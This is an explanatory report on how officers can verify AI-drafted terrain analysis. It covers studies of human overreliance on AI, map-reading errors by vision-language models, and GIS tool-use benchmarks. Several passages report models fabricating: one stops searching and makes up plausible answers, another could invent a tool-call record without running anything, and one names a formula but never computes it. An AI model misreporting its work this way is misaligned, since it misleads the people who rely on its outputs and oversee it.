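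People accepted more wrong AI suggestions when the maze was larger. On the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, highlighting the AI's path made them accept fewer wrong suggestions. On smaller mazes it made no clear difference, perhaps because people could solve those without help. When the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", people did no better than when they saw the answer alone.

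People accepted the fewest wrong answers when the error was obvious. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue where it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people gave up more pay to get a highlighted path than a written one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that relying on a wrong answer is partly a choice, which people make by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit.

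The written directions are the closest match to a terrain draft, because in both cases the reader has to turn words into a route across a picture, and a valley described in prose is at least as hard to picture. But mazes are easier to check in almost every other way. The maze was on the screen beside the directions, while the reviewer's map may be in another tent. Each maze also had only one right exit, whereas what counts as "key terrain" depends on the mission. And a false sentence about a bare ridge looks just like a true one, but every wrong maze explanation visibly took the path through a wall.

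The workers in the experiments also earned about $4 for 20 minutes and risked nothing, while an officer has far more reason to check but less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to high-stakes work. The experiments support making terrain checks easier, for example by putting a map beside the draft with the hill, ridge and bridge marked, but they don't show how many officers would use the map.

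Drawing on a review of earlier work, Fok (2023) also argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't make that easy. A model's explanation that Hill 320 "dominates the surrounding area" doesn't let a reviewer do this. A list of the three heights and two distances the model used would help, because the reviewer could look each one up.

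Later evidence suggests that easy access isn't enough. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them. A web search was one click away, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked nearly everything and others never checked. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer, so they weren't saving their effort for the riskiest claims. A written ranking might help people do that, but the study didn't test one.

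Yazan and colleagues found that consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. They deliberately chose questions with misleading search results, so this is weaker evidence against searching than it seems, though it is still a reason to be wary of poor sources. A reviewer who confirms a village in a gazetteer may also feel surer of the rest of the paragraph, including an unchecked claim about a ridge.

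Surveys also suggest that many people don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content and another in which 66% of employees trusted it without checking. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of ordinary office work, and soldiers may behave differently.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who reviewed AI-generated data analyses. They first asked what the tool had done, and examined whether the results made sense once something looked wrong. A terrain draft may never look wrong, so a reviewer who waits for a warning sign may never check the map. Choosing which claims to check before judging how the draft reads would avoid this.

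A staff's beliefs about its model's reliability could matter just as much. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a set of AI-written briefs. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them. When he gave it the true error rate, it let none through. Human reviewers may react less strongly, but the result is a reason to be careful about using a vendor's accuracy figure as p.

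### Map-reading skill and better tools

In December 2026, Sampson reported in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* that the Army was putting renewed emphasis on basic soldiering skills because soldiers may lose GPS and radio in future wars. According to the U.S. Army Reserve, the Army's top enlisted soldier already wanted to bring land navigation back to the Basic Leader Course in 2022 and said every soldier must be proficient at it. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, also argues for training in both technology and basic skills, citing Mexican officers who increasingly use GPS to find drug plantations in rugged country.

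Better equipment solves part of this problem. *2nd Cavalry Regiment builds expertise ahead of new nav tech roll out* (McCarty, 2024) describes soldiers training on a vehicle navigation system that resists jamming and false signals. If such systems work well enough, fewer soldiers will need a compass to find their position. Training time is also limited, and drawing profiles leaves less of it for learning to use the software that computes them in seconds.

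But this argument is mostly about navigation, and reviewing a terrain draft takes a different skill. An officer can't learn what the ridge hides from a perfect GPS position on Hill 320. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Military Topographic Map II* treats "reading the terrain" as a separate ability from using the map, protractor and compass, and calls basic mastery of it essential. An officer with that ability would look at the contours between the hill and the bridge before accepting the claim, knowing that the word "low" isn't enough to confirm it.

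Skill also changes the ranking. If an inexperienced officer needs an hour to draw the ridge profile instead of 15 minutes, the score for that check falls from 14.4 to 3.6. The check is still worth making, but the maze experiments suggest that people are less likely to make it. Software could cut the time to a minute and raise the score to 216, a much larger gain than practice at drawing by hand can produce. Software is therefore the better way to do the calculation as long as it is working.

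The officer still has to decide that the ridge needs checking, give the software the right heights for the observer and target, and notice when the answer makes no sense. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) proposes that the Army draw a "competence line" separating tasks for machines, tasks that people and machines share, and skills that soldiers must still be able to use without help. Reading contours well enough to question a model's description of the terrain is one of the skills to keep. Drawing a profile by hand is a useful fallback that needs only occasional practice.

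This is a judgment, because nobody appears to have measured whether good map readers catch more errors in a model's terrain draft. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a study that may help a little. Psychologists at the University of Texas at Arlington plan to use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. Hunter Ball, one of the study's leaders, expects people to differ, and thinks that someone with low cognitive ability might do well to always rely on the aid. A more direct test would give officers of varying skill a map, twenty minutes, and the same draft with several false claims planted in it.

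## What changes when the model has maps or GIS tools

A staff could give the map to the model instead of leaving officers to check its draft against the map. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose this for the whole of IPB. Their system would extract roads, rivers and mountains from digital map images, layer them with weather data, and use the result to predict what the enemy might do. They consider this feasible with current AI, but they present a design rather than trial results.

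A model can receive terrain data as a picture of a map, which it has to read itself. It can instead call GIS tools that compute answers from stored layers, but it has to choose what to compute and from which data.

### Reading contours from a picture

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can read the numbers on a contour map but often attach them to the wrong lines. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested this with contour plots that had printed values on only two lines, the innermost labelled ring around a point A and the next ring outward. The model had to decide whether A was higher or lower than most of the ground around it. A is on a hill if the inner ring has the higher value and in a hollow if it has the lower.

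In half of the plots, the label nearest to A belonged to the inner ring. In the other half, Kawakatsu and colleagues moved the labels along their lines so that the outer ring's label was nearest. Every value stayed on its own line, so the right answer didn't change. A reader who always assigns the number nearest to A to the inner ring would get every plot in the first half right and every plot in the second half wrong.

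The table shows how often three commercial models answered correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Nearest label is the right one | Nearest label is misleading | Misleading label, magnified crop around A | Misleading label, whole image at twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% | 99% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% | 81% | 63% |

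Weaker models did worse. GPT-6 Luna fell from 82% to 21%, and Gemma-4 31B, an open model, fell from 73% to 29%. Nine of the twelve models tested (ten open, two from OpenAI) scored below chance when the label was misleading. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these nine were mostly following the wrong label. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, but they explain little of this. Excluding them would raise Qwen3.8 27B's score only from 21% to about 27%.

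The plots are not hard for people. In a blind check, two of the researchers gave the right answer 107 times out of 108. Misread digits do not fully explain the models' errors, because most models still did worse on the misleading plots when they had copied out both values correctly.

The same error appeared on contour maps drawn from Japan's official elevation data, with a contour every 10 m and a thick, labelled line every 50 m. In the test closest to military use, Kawakatsu and colleagues drew a trail on these maps and asked the models whether it crossed the contour at a given height. Moving the labels significantly reduced accuracy in seven of the ten open models, with Gemma-4 31B's accuracy falling from 83% to 37%. They did not run this test on the commercial models.

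On such a map, misreading one labelled line as the next changes a height by 50 m. If a model read the 300 m ridge near Hill 320 as 250 m, the sight line would seem to clear even 10 m trees on the ridge by 49 m, but those trees hide the vehicle on the bridge.

It is less clear how often ordinary maps cause this error. Kawakatsu and colleagues drew 400 random pieces of Japanese terrain and let a common plotting program place the labels. For 78% of the points inside a labelled ring, the nearest label belonged to a line other than the innermost ring. But it belonged to the next labelled line outward, as in the main test, at fewer than 6% of points. On a sample of those points, only one of the ten open models did significantly worse than on other points. However, the models scored only 25 to 62% on these maps, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

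Kawakatsu and colleagues tried 11 remedies on the open models, including clearer instructions, worked examples and a zoom tool, and none removed the problem in any model. For the commercial models, the magnified crop helped most. It also cut out distant lines, which may explain part of the gain. A staff that has to use a picture should therefore crop it closely around the ridge instead of supplying the whole sheet.

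Putting the map's content into words worked better still. On another set of Japanese terrain maps, adding one sentence that gave the heights of the two rings around the point raised accuracy from 84% to 100% for Gemma-4 31B and from 61% to 99% for Qwen3.8 27B. The models could have answered from that sentence alone, so they may not have read the map any better. But the result agrees with the gain Truong and colleagues saw when they supplied coordinates, and it supports giving a model heights as numbers.

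The earlier paper *Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in route finding. Its benchmark, MapBench, asks models to write directions between two landmarks on a map image, with 1,649 tasks on 100 maps of places such as zoos, campuses, cities and national parks. GPT-4o's routes averaged 1.4 to 2.8 times the length of the shortest route, depending on the type of map, with the highest ratio on trail maps. Making the model work in steps shortened its routes on trail maps but lengthened them on national park maps. All four models in the study date from 2024, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about current models.

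### From a question to a tool result

A GIS tool takes heights straight from the data, so nobody has to match labels to lines. But the model still has to get several steps right before the software can answer a question about Hill 320:

1. Turn "Does Hill 320 provide observation of the bridge?" into a line-of-sight test between two points.
2. Choose the tool and the layers, such as ground heights and tree heights.
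3. Convert the layers to the same coordinate system.
4. Set the parameters, including the positions and heights of the observer and the target.
5. Run the tool and put its result into a sentence.

*TerraLogic* (Yan, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar chain on 545 tasks with aerial, satellite and infrared images, such as finding buildings within a given distance of water. GPT-4o chose the right tool 72% of the time but supplied the right arguments (the tool's inputs) only 24% of the time. Its final answer was right in 26% of tasks. On tasks that combined image reading, geometry and measurement, it got 35% right overall but only 10% when they needed four or more tool steps.

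The table shows how each model's errors were divided. Each row adds up to about 100%, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean few errors.

| Model | Format: the call isn't valid | Perception: the model misreads the image | Reasoning | Tool use: wrong tool or invalid parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 41% | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 12% | 21% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 9% | 23% | 2% |

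These models are old, and invalid calls have since become much rarer. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in July 2026 on 349 tasks adapted from questions GIS professionals posted online. The models had 128 tools, and a typical task needed about 12 steps. For the four strongest models, only 3 to 4% of tool calls returned an error. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still solved only 32.7% of the tasks.

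Most of the remaining errors are harder to notice. Pothuri and colleagues point out that a run can finish without an error message and still give a wrong map. In 28% of the failed runs the model left out a necessary step, and in 18% it did the steps in the wrong order, most often by changing a grid's cell size after calculating slope instead of before. Wrong parameters or formulas appeared in only 8%.

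Their 63 terrain tasks, which involve products such as slope and drainage, are the closest published match to the terrain judgments in IPB. The best score on them was 28.6%, but the scoring was strict, and many terrain results fell just outside the permitted tolerance. An error that small might not matter for a ridge that the sight line clears by 9 m, but it could reverse the answer for the wooded ridge, where the margin is less than a metre. None of these benchmarks gives a separate score for visibility or cross-country movement, and nobody else appears to have published one.

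A model can also write its own GIS code instead of calling ready-made tools. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026) cites a finding that 58% of the code models write for Earth Engine, Google's platform for satellite data, fails to run. That is a good reason to give a model a fixed set of tools, although code that fails to run doesn't produce misleading results.

### Searches that stop too early

Models often stop searching too soon, so they may miss some of the avenues of approach into an area. Checking whether Hill 320 overlooks the bridge doesn't require a search, because both points are already known.

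Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVGeoQA*, gave models requests from drivers in three Chinese cities who wanted to charge an electric car and do something else nearby. One tool listed the charging stations within 5 km of a point, and the model had to move the point to search farther. In Hangzhou, the models' first two suggestions included a correct station 53% of the time when the best one was within 10 km, but 35% of the time with no limit on distance. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to models that stopped searching and made up a plausible answer from what they had already found. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did search farther, making two long moves, but overlooked a suitable station nearer to the start.

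*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models search using photographs instead of map data. It placed 23 models in stored Google Street View scenes, where the models could turn, zoom and move. The best score was 35% on tasks that required finding, reading or counting objects out of sight of the starting point.

Mao and colleagues then classified the failures of four models. Poor navigation, such as inefficient routes or losing track of places already searched, appeared in 60 to 80% of failed attempts, depending on the task. Image-reading errors appeared in 14 to 35% and tool-use errors in 4 to 15%. These shares are approximate because language models did most of the labelling, guided by 160 attempts that people had labelled.

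A model's skill at recognising a place did not reliably predict its skill at searching it. GPT-5.4 ranked third at locating its starting point on one set of scenes but tied for 18th at finding objects. More freedom to explore didn't always help. On scenes from the GeoGuessr world championship, 9 of 13 models located their starting point better when they couldn't move at all, largely because they were less likely to run out of steps.

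A model with a perfect elevation grid could therefore find the northern valley, stop there, and report it as the only avenue of approach. To catch this, the reviewer needs to know which area the model searched as well as what it found.

### A result that somebody else can rerun

If the software logs each tool call, the reviewer has a record of the calls as well as the answer. The record below is invented and uses the figures from the earlier Hill 320 calculation. A real record would also give the map zone and square for each grid reference.

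| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an observer on Hill 320 see a vehicle on the bridge? |
| Tool | Line of sight, version 4.2 |
| Elevation data | FABDEM, 30 m cells, trees and buildings removed; based on radar data from 2010–2015 |
| Observer | Grid 41200 60500; ground at 320 m; eye 2 m above ground |
| Target | Grid 45200 60500; bridge deck at 300 m (from the packet); top of vehicle 2 m above deck |
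| Trees added | None |
| Curvature and refraction | Included, coefficient 1/7 |
| Result | Visible; the line passes 9.2 m above the ridge, which is 300 m high and 2.5 km from the observer |
| Run | 4 December 2026, 0915 |

The geospatial cell can repeat this calculation exactly, or change one entry and see whether the answer changes. If the draft said only "Hill 320 provides observation of the bridge", the cell would have to choose its own positions, heights and data, and if its answer differed from the draft's, nobody could tell why.

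A reviewer with no map can use the record too. The two grid references have the same northing, and their eastings differ by 4,000 m, so the bridge is 4 km east of the hill, as the draft states. The reviewer can also check the 9.2 m figure with a calculator. The entry "Trees added: None" lets the reviewer question the effect of trees, which the word "low" in the original paragraph obscured.

The software has to write the record of tool calls, because a model could invent a convincing one without running anything, much as GPT-4.1 named a formula for an area but didn't carry out the calculation. Pothuri and colleagues' test system logs every call with its inputs, its result and any error. The geospatial cell should rerun the logged call rather than the original prompt, since the model might choose different inputs the second time.

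A complete and genuine record can still contain the following errors.

| Error | What happens | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hill | The tool gives a correct answer for another 320 m summit | Compare the grid reference with the order or a map |
| Bare-earth data for a wooded ridge | The tool reports a clear view, but 10 m trees block it | Look for the entry on trees, then find a recent photograph |
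| Wrong target height | The grid gives the river's height instead of the deck's, so the tool places the vehicle too low | Ask where the height came from |
| Wrong unit | The tool treats an eye height of 6 feet as 6 m | Compare the height with that of a person |
| Old data | The trees have grown, or the bridge has gone | Compare the date of the data with recent reports |
| Overstated conclusion | The result is "visible", but the draft says the hill "dominates the crossing" | Read the sentence beside the result |

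Small mistakes in these entries can change the answer, though not always. If the river is 6 m below the deck, entering the river's height instead of the deck's reduces the clearance over the bare ridge from 9.2 m to about 5.5 m, so the view is still clear. But with 10 m trees on the ridge, entering an eye height of 6 m instead of 2 m changes the result from blocked by 0.75 m to clear by 0.75 m.

Models don't always use a correct result, as in the last row of the table. One remedy in *TerraArt* was a tool that returned the true value of the ring around A. After receiving that value, Gemma-4 31B still answered correctly on only 48% of the misleading plots, compared with 71% of the others. Kawakatsu and colleagues didn't test whether this difference was statistically significant.

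A record for the northern valley would need many more entries, since movement depends on soil, water and vegetation as well as height. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a useful template, a 2021 NATO standard for predicting where vehicles can go. The standard lets analysts tag each terrain input as measured, inferred or notional and note its uncertainty. In the valley, the slope might be measured, the soil type inferred from a regional map, and the soil moisture notional, meaning assumed. A commander could then see that the word "passable" depends on an assumption about soil moisture.

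### How much checking tools can replace

There is a strong case for giving the model tools. The earlier calculation for the bare ridge was close to a guess with heights from a model's memory, but fairly reliable with Copernicus heights. Software can also test hundreds of observer positions along the eastern side of Hill 320, far more than anyone would check by hand. An officer with no GIS licence or training could ask for all this in plain words, provided the model is on a network that holds the data.

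The benchmark scores may also make tools look less reliable than they would be for this job, because a single line-of-sight test is much simpler than a 12-step analysis and models keep improving. Pothuri and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, which they kept out of their test, write the reference solutions for all 349 tasks. Three GIS experts then traced the solutions step by step and found some serious defects, including a slope calculated from a grid with positions in degrees and heights in metres. Even so, the model was usable for this task, which suggests that a strong model and an expert reviewer can already do much of the work together.

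A staff could design the tool to prevent several of the remaining errors. The tool could take the positions of the hill and the bridge directly from the order, offer a short list of standard vehicle heights, and run only after someone has entered a tree height or marked it as unknown. The model could then make far fewer kinds of mistakes than it can with 128 tools.

The reviewer would still have to check the inputs, but this takes less time than drawing a profile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model used the wrong hill, and that the loss is again 600 minutes. Suppose also that comparing the grid reference with the order takes two minutes and always reveals the error. On the scale used earlier to rank checks, this comparison scores 15, slightly more than the 14.4 for drawing the ridge profile by hand.

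The elevation data can't show how tall the trees on the ridge are today, so the reviewer can ask for two runs, one with no trees and one with 10 m trees. If both give "visible", the trees hardly matter. For Hill 320 the results differ, so the scouts still have to go and look.
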